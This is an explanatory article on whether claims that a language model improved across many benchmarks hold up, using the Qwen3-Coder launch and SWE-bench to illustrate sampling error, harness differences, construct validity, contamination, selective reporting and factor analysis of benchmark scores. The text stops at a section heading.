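# Claims that a language model improved across many benchmarks: how far they hold and carry over

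## What it means to say a model improved across many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. When a developer releases a new model, the announcement usually includes a table comparing its scores with those of older or competing models, often on a dozen benchmarks or more. The developer measures the improvement against one of those other scores, called the baseline. Near the table, the developer then makes a broader claim, such as that the new model is better at coding or simply better. A multi-benchmark claim is a statement that a model is better in general, supported by scores on several benchmarks.

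Most of the benchmarks in these tables are capability benchmarks, which test what a model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or writing software. Developers also base claims on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, for example whether it answers honestly or refrains from cheating. They draw claims from scores in much the same way for both kinds.

### How a score comes about

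*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 problems right scores 90%. Readers infer the model's reasoning ability from that score, and the inference can be wrong even if every answer was graded accurately.

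A model's score depends on the evaluation setup as well as on the questions and the scoring rule. The setup includes the wording of the prompt, the scoring method, the limit on answer length, the software that serves the model, and the sampling settings. Sampling matters because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the candidates, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. On the download page for the coding model Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.7 and room for 65,536 tokens of output. Temperature controls how often the model draws less likely tokens. A tester who chooses other values may get a different score.

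The setup also includes the harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model and handles its answers. For an agent, a model that works through a task in many turns, the harness supplies the tools, the memory and the loop that determines when to stop. Testers often report the result as pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves when only one attempt per task counts.

Claims about coding have relied most on SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. A model receives an issue and the project's code and must edit the code so that the project's tests pass. The score is the percentage of issues resolved.

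The best model in that first paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. Developers have mostly reported scores on a smaller version, SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, leaving a set of 500. By February 2026, the best score on that set was 80.9%.

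### From a table to a claim: Qwen3-Coder

Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the 480 billion numbers that training adjusts, and run the model themselves. Like other current models, it was trained in two phases. The first used 7.5 trillion tokens of text, 70% of them code. The second, post-training, can use supervised fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Alibaba ran reinforcement learning for Qwen3-Coder on software tasks in up to 20,000 separate computing environments at once.

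*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) uses this launch to show how a claim grows. Most of its authors work at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. They count eight coding-related tasks in the launch post, five of which involve resolving issues in the style of SWE-bench. The post summed up the results as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks", as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025) in *Qwen3-Coder*.

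*Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Qwen3-Coder outscored two open-weight competitors, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, on all 13 benchmarks shown, which covered coding, web browsing and the use of software tools. But it outscored Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, on only six. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder resolved 67% of the problems, compared with 65.4% for Kimi K2 and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.

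Other writers then made stronger claims. Chen (2025), in *China's Alibaba Releases Open-Source AI Coding Model That Rivals Claude 4*, described a model that "matches and surpasses some of the most powerful products worldwide". A week after the launch, Digital Applied wrote in a blog post, *Chinese AI Models Beat GPT-4* (2025), that Chinese models "aren't just competing—they're winning" and that Qwen3-Coder "leads at 67%". The post's own table shows three American models above 70%.

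Shibaev and colleagues call the difference between what the scores measure and what people take them to mean the "meaning gap". They don't accuse anyone of bad faith, and they find each step understandable on its own. A launch post has to be short, and a reporter has to say what the numbers are for. But a reader who sees only the last version of the claim can't know that most of the coding evidence came from one type of task.

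### Five steps from scores to a broad claim

A broad claim follows from a table of scores only if five conditions hold. They build on one another, though a developer can meet a later one despite having been careless about an earlier one.

(1) The difference is not due to chance. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the gap between 67% and 65.4% is eight problems, and Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Qwen3-Coder is five. Randomness in sampling the models' answers can shift a score by a handful of problems, and so can the choice of problems for the test. If the difference is due to chance, a second run or a fresh set of similar problems can reverse the two models' order.

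(2) The models were tested in the same way. The SWE-bench Verified figures above come from runs in one harness, OpenHands, with a limit of 100 turns. VentureBeat reported that Qwen3-Coder reached 69.6% with 500 turns, a gain of 2.6 points, which is more than its lead over Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 4 appears at 68% in one account of the launch, at 70.4% in VentureBeat's and at 72.7% in a table from Digital Applied, which does not state a harness. The research group Epoch AI judges that the harness determines performance on this benchmark as much as the model's capability does. The SWE-bench website now has a default view in which every model runs in the same simple harness, but there is no settled standard. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". If this condition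 fails, the gap between the models comes from the setup, and shrinks or disappears once both get the same one.

(3) The benchmarks measure the abilities that the claim names. Psychologists call the degree to which a test does this its construct validity. They needed the idea for traits like personality, which nobody can check directly, and "coding ability" is similar. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python problems, and 46% of them come from a single project, the web framework Django. Epoch AI notes that most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour. It can still be a good test of fixing issues in well-known Python projects, but a claim based on it should name an ability close to that.

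Scoring can also be faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 problems, ones that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and judged that 59.4% of these had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one, the tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro at about 30%. When construct validity is poor, the score and the claimed ability can each improve without the other.

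(4) The gain transfers, meaning that the model also improved on tasks that differ from those it was trained or tuned on. A claim about coding in general depends on transfer. Qwen claimed transfer in its launch post, writing that reinforcement learning on code had "brought gains to other tasks", but the same post gives SWE-bench as an example of the work its longer agent training was for. Five issue-resolution benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of transfer, because they are close to what the developer was training for. Held-out benchmarks, which played no part in training, tuning or selecting the model, are better evidence.

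Contamination is a more direct problem. It occurs when the training data contains the test questions or their answers. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw them. The risk is high for SWE-bench because its problems and their fixes are public, on a site that many model developers use for training data. Outsiders can rerun Qwen3-Coder as often as they like, but they cannot search its training data for the test problems because Alibaba has not published that data.

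A benchmark can also lose its value without a leak. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams work to raise the same score, the techniques that survive are those that suit that benchmark. Shibaev and colleagues list the possible explanations of a high score on SWE-bench Verified: skill that carries over to other coding tasks, skill confined to this family of tasks, unintended tuning to the benchmark's format or harness, accidental contamination, or some mixture. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is right, and Shibaev and colleagues ran training experiments to test for transfer. If there is no transfer, the model improves on the reported benchmarks and close relatives of them but performs no better, or even worse, on other work in the same field.

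(5) The gain holds in use. Each SWE-bench issue comes with a written description and tests that determine when the work is finished. OpenAI notes that the original issues were written for people, often in the middle of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A company's private code may also look quite different from the 12 popular public projects in the benchmark. Writers about models readily assume that benchmark results carry over to use. Alibaba Cloud said its training enabled the model to solve "complex, real-world problems" and in the next sentence presented the SWE-bench Verified result as the consequence. Digital Applied's buying guide recommends Kimi K2 for bug fixing, saying it has the highest SWE-bench score, although the table in the same post puts Qwen3-Coder two points higher. If this claim fails, engineers who switch to the higher-scoring model get no more or better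 work done than before.

### Three different claims

Much confusion about benchmarks comes from treating three claims as one.

"The model scores higher on these benchmarks" is a report of test results. It requires only that the difference is larger than chance and that the models were treated equally. Qwen claimed, for example, that Qwen3-Coder had the best result among open-source models on SWE-bench Verified without test-time scaling (spending extra computation on each problem when the model runs). Anyone with the model and enough hardware can check this claim, and it remains useful even if the benchmark later turns out to have faults.

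The claim that "the model is more capable in this domain" covers tasks that are not in the table. For coding, these would include finishing a half-written function, finding the cause of a bug, answering questions about unfamiliar code, and doing all of this in languages other than Python. The claim requires construct validity and transfer within the domain, and the variety of the benchmarks matters more than their number. Eight coding benchmarks provide less support than their number suggests if five of them pose the same type of task. If the claim is also meant to advise software developers, it has to hold in actual use as well.

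"The model is better in general" extends the claim to everything people use a model for, including mathematics, writing and medicine. A specialised coding model may well not be better in this sense, and its developer may not say that it is. Qwen did write that the first phase of training had preserved the model's "general and math abilities", but the 13 benchmarks in the comparison all tested agentic work such as coding, browsing and tool use, so they could not have shown a loss in either.

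Shibaev and colleagues think some evidence can support general claims of improvement. Developers of large general-purpose models usually report results across many fields, including some unrelated to coding, and Shibaev and colleagues consider this stronger evidence of real improvement than gains on a cluster of similar tests. They also accept a large and consistent gap between two models, even on a single benchmark, as reasonable evidence that their capabilities differ. They are more doubtful when the models' scores are close or when someone has tuned a model for the benchmark. Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2, for example, were 1.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Scores are least useful for choosing between models about this close, although this is when a buyer would most want to rely on them.

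## How much of a score table could be chance

Suppose a developer gives an old and a new model the same 500 questions. The old model gets 350 right, or 70%, and the new one 360, or 72%. The two-point gap could have been different with other questions of the same kind, or in another run. The developer can estimate how much the gap would vary, but most score tables omit this estimate.

### The error on a score

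Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a large, unseen pool of similar questions. A model has a true score on that pool, and its benchmark score is an estimate of it. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the estimate's error. If every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. For the old model this gives √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points, and for the new model 2.01 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which for the old model means 66.0% to 74.0%. If the developer drew fresh questions many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

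The gap between the models has a standard error of its own. If all we have is the two scores, or if the models answered different questions, it is

SE of the difference = √(2.05² + 2.01²) ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% interval for the new model's lead is then −3.6 to +7.6 points, so the data are consistent with either a large improvement or a decline.

### Comparing the models question by question

The calculation above wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models on each question. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, cannot favour either. Suppose the models disagree on only 60 questions, of which the new model wins 35 and the old model 25. With w and l for the shares of questions won and lost, the standard error is

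SE = √((w + l − (w − l)²) / n) = √((0.07 + 0.05 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 1.5 points

The interval narrows to between −1.0 and +5.0, which still includes zero. A sign test leads to much the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25, in either direction, would happen about a quarter of the time.

Pairing reduces the error more when the two models tend to miss the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, computed paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of a single score. By that rule of thumb, the paired error in the example would be 2.0 points rather than 1.5. A typical pair of models would then disagree on about 100 questions, so the example is a fairly easy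 case. On SWE-bench Verified, which follows the rule, the difference between Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2 has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Their scores were 1.6 points apart, so the lead could easily be chance.

How many questions would it take to settle a two-point gap? Miller gives a formula for planning a test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / gap²

The 1.96 holds false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. With the numbers above, n is 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.02², or about 2,350 questions. Miller's own example, with a three-point gap and models whose scores on a question never vary, comes to 969, and he suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. (There is a slip in the example. Under the conditions he states the variance should be 1/12, not 1/9, and the answer about 730.)

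Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked two public leaderboards for score gaps too small to detect reliably with the number of questions in the benchmark. A gap had to reach 2.8 standard errors, which is stricter than the 1.96 required for ordinary significance. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten fell short, as did 11 of 40 pairs on an older leaderboard. Falling short doesn't show that two models are equal.

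### Questions in groups, and small benchmarks

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. In a reading test with several questions on each passage they aren't, because a model that misreads the passage may lose all of them together. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE (clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs. For a paired comparison, the differences between the models' scores replace the scores.

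Suppose the 500 questions in the example belong to 100 passages, five to each. In the extreme case, the new model wins every question on seven passages, the old model wins every question on five, and they tie on the rest. The count is still 35 to 25, but there are only 100 independent observations, and the standard error is 3.5 points. Real benchmarks can come close to this. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that correcting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by subject, the number of unresolved neighbours rose from four to six. SWE-bench Verified may have the same weakness, since a model that happens to be good at Django gains on nearly half of the problems at once.

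The formulas also need a fair number of questions, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true scores and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, it did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions, less often. The problem is clearest for very high or very low scores. If a model solves all 15 problems of an AIME mathematics contest, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty.

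For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

which for 15 out of 15 runs from 80% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely gives almost the same range. For small benchmarks with grouped questions or paired models, only the Bayesian methods held up in their simulations. At 500 questions the choice hardly matters: Wilson's interval for the old model is 65.8% to 73.9%, against 66.0% to 74.0% before.

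### Repeated answers and repeated training

When a model answers each question once, the standard error of its score reflects both differences in difficulty between questions and variation in the model's answers to the same question. Miller writes the variance of the score as the sum of these two variances, divided by the number of questions. If the model answers each question K times and the developer averages the results, the part due to varying answers shrinks by a factor of K, and the part due to the questions doesn't change. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

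Averaging over many answers can help more in paired comparisons. Wang found that in these comparisons, variation among a model's answers to the same question usually exceeds variation from the choice of questions, because current models tend to do badly on the same questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 questions, two models typically have to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing and averaging over many answers lowers this to two to four points.

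Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation in agents' answers directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent would disagree on roughly 110 of the 500 tasks.

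Setting the temperature to zero did not help, because small numerical differences in the serving software still changed an occasional token, and the runs then diverged. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django issue were identical for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature because it can turn a model that is right 60% of the time on a question into one that is always right, and one that is right 40% of the time into one that is always wrong. This increases the differences between questions, which averaging repeated runs cannot remove.

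Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Those runs would show only which agent is better on these 500 tasks. Wang objects to error bars based on reruns alone because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, reports an interval for how much scores could change with a different set of tasks, a separate figure for the noise between runs, and paired tests for ranking the models.

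Training is also random, so two models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points can end up with different abilities. Wang compared such pairs and found more significant differences than expected by chance on one benchmark, and fewer on another. Someone choosing between two released models can ignore this, since they will use those exact models. But a developer who claims that a new training method works better needs several training runs of each method, and can't make up for missing runs with more questions or more answers.

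### Two meanings of accuracy: NIST AI 800-3

Whether the choice of questions should count as error depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the questions that might have been in it. If each model in the example always gave the same answer to a given question, the difference in benchmark accuracy would be exactly two points, with no error, but the difference in generalized accuracy would still have a standard error of 1.5 points.

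Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares three ways of computing the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. Taking the simple average and dividing the standard deviation by √n gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it counts the choice of questions as a source of error even though the questions are fixed. The method is valid for generalized accuracy, and running each question several times narrows the intervals. A generalized linear mixed model gave the narrowest intervals. All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

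A mixed model estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is at the same time. In its simplest form it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance that the model answers that question correctly. The estimates say something about the benchmark as well. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks had about the same average score, 83%, but for different reasons. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more between questions. On a task about logical fallacies they were less consistent on the same question.

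The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model, which assumes that the question difficulties and the other random terms are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The simple form above also assumes that a hard question is harder for every model by the same amount on the log-odds scale, and that repeated answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. A block of faulty questions that no model can pass breaks the assumption of normal distributions, and questions about a shared passage break independence unless the analyst adds a term for the passage. NIST notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. They can't use the scores to check that the questions are a fair sample of the wider pool, which the simple average also assumes.

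### Ten benchmarks

A launch table has many rows, and this works against the developer's claim in one way and for it in another. Suppose the two models are equally good and someone compares them on ten independent benchmarks, testing each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Half of the false positives would favour the old model, so the chance of at least one false improvement is about 22%. That is still high when the best result in the table may become the headline. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the example, this raises the lead needed on any one benchmark from 3.0 points to 4.3. Holm's method controls the same risk and is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on.

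Comparing many models on a single benchmark can also produce false positives. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), testing all six pairs among four equally good models yields at least one false positive up to 26% of the time if the tests are independent. In simulation the rate was lower, about 19%, because the pairs share models and questions.

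Suppose that the new model wins by two points on all ten benchmarks, each with 500 questions and a paired standard error of 1.5. None of the ten leads is significant by itself. But if the models were equal, each score would be as likely to fall as to rise, and the chance that all ten rise would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. This is a one-sided figure, and counting ten falls as equally surprising doubles it. Nine rises out of ten would happen only about 1% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the leads gives a stronger result. Wang suggests dividing each lead by its standard error and combining the results, which here gives 1.3 × √10, or about 4.1 standard errors.

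The 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten scores rise assumes that the models are equally good on each benchmark. Only the draw of questions and answers could then separate their scores, and those draws are independent from one benchmark to the next. Readers usually want to know whether the new model is better in general. A model that isn't could still have a real advantage on one type of task, or a more generous token limit, that raises several scores together. This correlation makes it more likely that all ten rise. If the new model's leads are normally distributed around zero, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two benchmarks, the chance is 1 in 11. If the ten benchmarks are effectively the same test, it is 1 in 2. Benchmark scores tend to be correlated, so counting the rows in a table overstates the evidence for general improvement.

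Qwen3-Coder beat Kimi K2 on all 13 benchmarks. If the two models were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,192 by the simple sign test. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the whole table, though it could explain the lead on SWE-bench Verified. But all 13 benchmarks tested agentic work, so a real advantage at that alone would be enough to explain the wins.

### The eleventh benchmark

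Together, the ten benchmarks contain 5,000 questions. Pooling them reduces the standard error of the average lead to about 0.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of +1.0 to +3.0. This interval applies only to further questions like those in the ten benchmarks, so we can't conclude from it that the new model will also win on an eleventh.

The true lead may differ from benchmark to benchmark. If τ is the standard deviation of those true leads, B the number of benchmarks, n the number of questions in each and σ² the variance of the paired differences, then the average lead has

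SE² = τ²/B + σ²/(B × n)

as an estimate for benchmarks of this kind in general. Suppose the ten leads average two points, but the true leads vary with a standard deviation of three. The standard error is now 1.1 points. With a million questions in every benchmark it would still be 0.95, because more questions shrink only the second term. For the eleventh benchmark alone, the chance that the new model is actually worse is about one in four, with 500 questions per benchmark or with a million.

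Hardy and colleagues prove the same limit for rankings of AI agents and estimate its size from nine agent benchmarks. They measure reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For ranking models across varied agent tasks, the projected reliability was 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread over nine. These figures assume that the nine benchmarks were drawn at random from those that might have been used, which is generous even for a neutral leaderboard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale, and its results are also sensitive to which benchmarks are included.

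### Reporting the best result

The calculations above also assume that the developer reports the results whatever they are. If the developer picks one result after seeing several, the usual error bars no longer apply, even if every number in the table is accurate.

Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a model's score. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that spread, the best of ten runs will on average be 2.3 points above the model's true mean. A developer who compared the best of ten runs with one ordinary run of the same model could seem to find an improvement larger than the two points in the example. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one harness, and its best run reached 26.4%.

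Picking a checkpoint, one of the versions of a model that developers save during training, works in a similar way, except that some checkpoints really are better. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, studied this mix of chance and real differences on 2,047 tabular datasets, using much simpler models than language models. Choosing among configurations by their test results raised the reported AUC, a measure of classification quality where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1, by an average of 0.040. Most of that gain was noise, which shrank as the datasets grew. A smaller part remained even at 100,000 rows because the chosen configurations were somewhat better. Roth doesn't establish how well the sizes of these effects apply to text. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

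Selective reporting is the biggest weakness in treating ten rises out of ten as evidence of improvement. Suppose two models are equally good and the developer runs 30 independent benchmarks. About 15 scores will rise by chance. There is a 98% chance that at least ten will rise, which lets the developer publish ten rises out of ten. A reader who sees only those ten would put the chance of that result at 1 in 1,024. If the developer runs 20 benchmarks, the chance of at least ten rises is 59%.

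Researchers in older fields of machine learning have shown how easily selective reporting can mislead readers. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) deliberately demonstrates this by reporting only twenty chosen datasets, which makes an idea with no merit appear to beat the baseline on all of them. It notes that an outsider has essentially no way to tell whether someone chose the subset before or after seeing the results. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), one method outperformed another on average over 66 datasets, but reporting only some of them could lead readers to the opposite conclusion.

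The choice of tasks can change a model's rank only so much. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 55 language models on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, then a leading benchmark. The order of the top five changed a great deal with the subset, but models that did poorly on all of the tasks generally could not reach the top five with any subset.

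## Whether many benchmarks measure many different abilities

Gains on ten benchmarks are good evidence of general improvement only if the benchmarks measure different abilities. Researchers check this by collecting the scores of many models and calculating how similarly the benchmarks rank them. Their main method, factor analysis, comes from psychology. It goes back to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

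### Factor analysis on a small table

Suppose four models take four benchmarks and get these (invented) percentages:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| B | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| C | 35 | 45 | 15 | 25 |
| D | 25 | 15 | 45 | 35 |

A and B beat C and D on every benchmark. But A is better than B at mathematics and worse at law and medicine, and C differs from D in the same way.

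A correlation measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Algebra and geometry have a correlation of 0.90, and so do law and medicine. The other four pairs have correlations of 0.52 or 0.62. Every correlation in the table is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

Factor analysis explains the correlations by a small number of unobserved quantities, the factors. With one factor, and with scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the equation is

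score = loading × factor + remainder

Each model has its own value of the factor, and each benchmark has its own loading. The remainder is specific to that model on that benchmark. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The best-fitting single factor in the example gives every benchmark a loading of 0.83, which implies a correlation of 0.68 for every pair. That is too low for algebra and geometry and too high for algebra and medicine. Adding a second factor, with positive loadings for mathematics and negative ones for law and medicine, removes most of the error. The first factor is then a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between benchmark scores.

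Analysts also calculate how much of the variation in the table lies along each independent dimension. These amounts, called eigenvalues, add up to the number of benchmarks. For these four benchmarks, they are 3.05, 0.76, 0.19 and 0. Overall strength accounts for 76% of the variation (3.05/4), and the contrast between mathematics and the professional subjects accounts for 19% (0.76/4).

The number of factors in the table depends on the rule for counting them. Kaiser's rule keeps factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning they account for more variation than a single benchmark does, and gives one factor. Another rule adds factors until they cover a fixed share of the variation, and gives two factors when that share is 85%. A third method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random numbers would produce in a table of the same size.

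### How strongly real benchmarks agree

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-copies and withdrawn models. The models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The choice of tests explains some of this correlation, because nine of the 12 used questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and three knowledge tests had correlations of at least 0.98 with one another.

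Later, more varied collections of benchmarks give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73.

A high correlation between two benchmarks is evidence that they measure the same ability, which is a problem if they are meant to measure different ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If their scores correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, they are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different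 categories, so the category made a small difference.

Some pairs of benchmarks can also be nearly uncorrelated even when the average correlation is high. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the largest dimension accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But the correlation between the coding benchmark HumanEval and the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, which is not one of the five, is 0.04. The analysis includes pairs with as few as five models in common, so this figure could also be far off.

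### Size and age

Much of the agreement between benchmarks may come from comparing very unequal models. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose scores span many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Kearns tested the same idea with model size, using 4,395 open-weight models and 19 sets of reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated the prediction errors instead.

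Size explains part of the agreement, but much of it remains unexplained. The rest isn't necessarily due to a general ability, because parameter count is a crude measure of what went into a model. Parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in the individual scores, and two models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training data.

Kearns also argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 problem sets, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation they share. In a new statistical model that includes parameter count and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, the largest two factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The S-shaped relation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with size adding little, because a version that kept this relation but left out parameter count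 gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%.

A new model that is no better in general has a 1 in 11 chance of winning all ten benchmarks if the correlation between the leads is 0.5, and about a 1 in 5 chance if it is 0.73. The correlation of 0.73 suits two models picked at random from a mixed collection. For two models of similar size and age, a correlation closer to Kearns's 0.48 is more appropriate.

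### Three factors, or five, or eight

Studies disagree more about the number of factors than about the strength of the largest. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 early models on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which means predicting the next token of a text. They used the Hull method, which weighs better fit against the number of factors. With so few models, the fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, but a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples produced much the same three groups.

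Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including understanding long documents and answering expert questions. They chose the number of factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a threshold of 85% of the variation. The eight factors changed little when they left out 30% of the models, and some merged when they allowed only six or seven. They do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

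They also required the factors to be uncorrelated. A general ability that affects every task must then be divided among several factors, so none can dominate. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate and found a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

Parallel analysis also gives different answers, partly because it depends on the number of models. Kearns had thousands of models, so random numbers produce eigenvalues barely above 1 and even a weak factor passes. Five factors passed in that analysis. Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis kept only one factor, but a single factor fitted their data badly because, as in the invented table, the dominant factor left a clear pattern unexplained. They got an acceptable fit by adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and by allowing for extra similarity between three pairs of tests.

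The number of factors is therefore a poor estimate of how many abilities language models have. It depends on the tasks, the models and the counting rule, and it leaves out any ability that no benchmark in the table tests.

### Zhu's two tests

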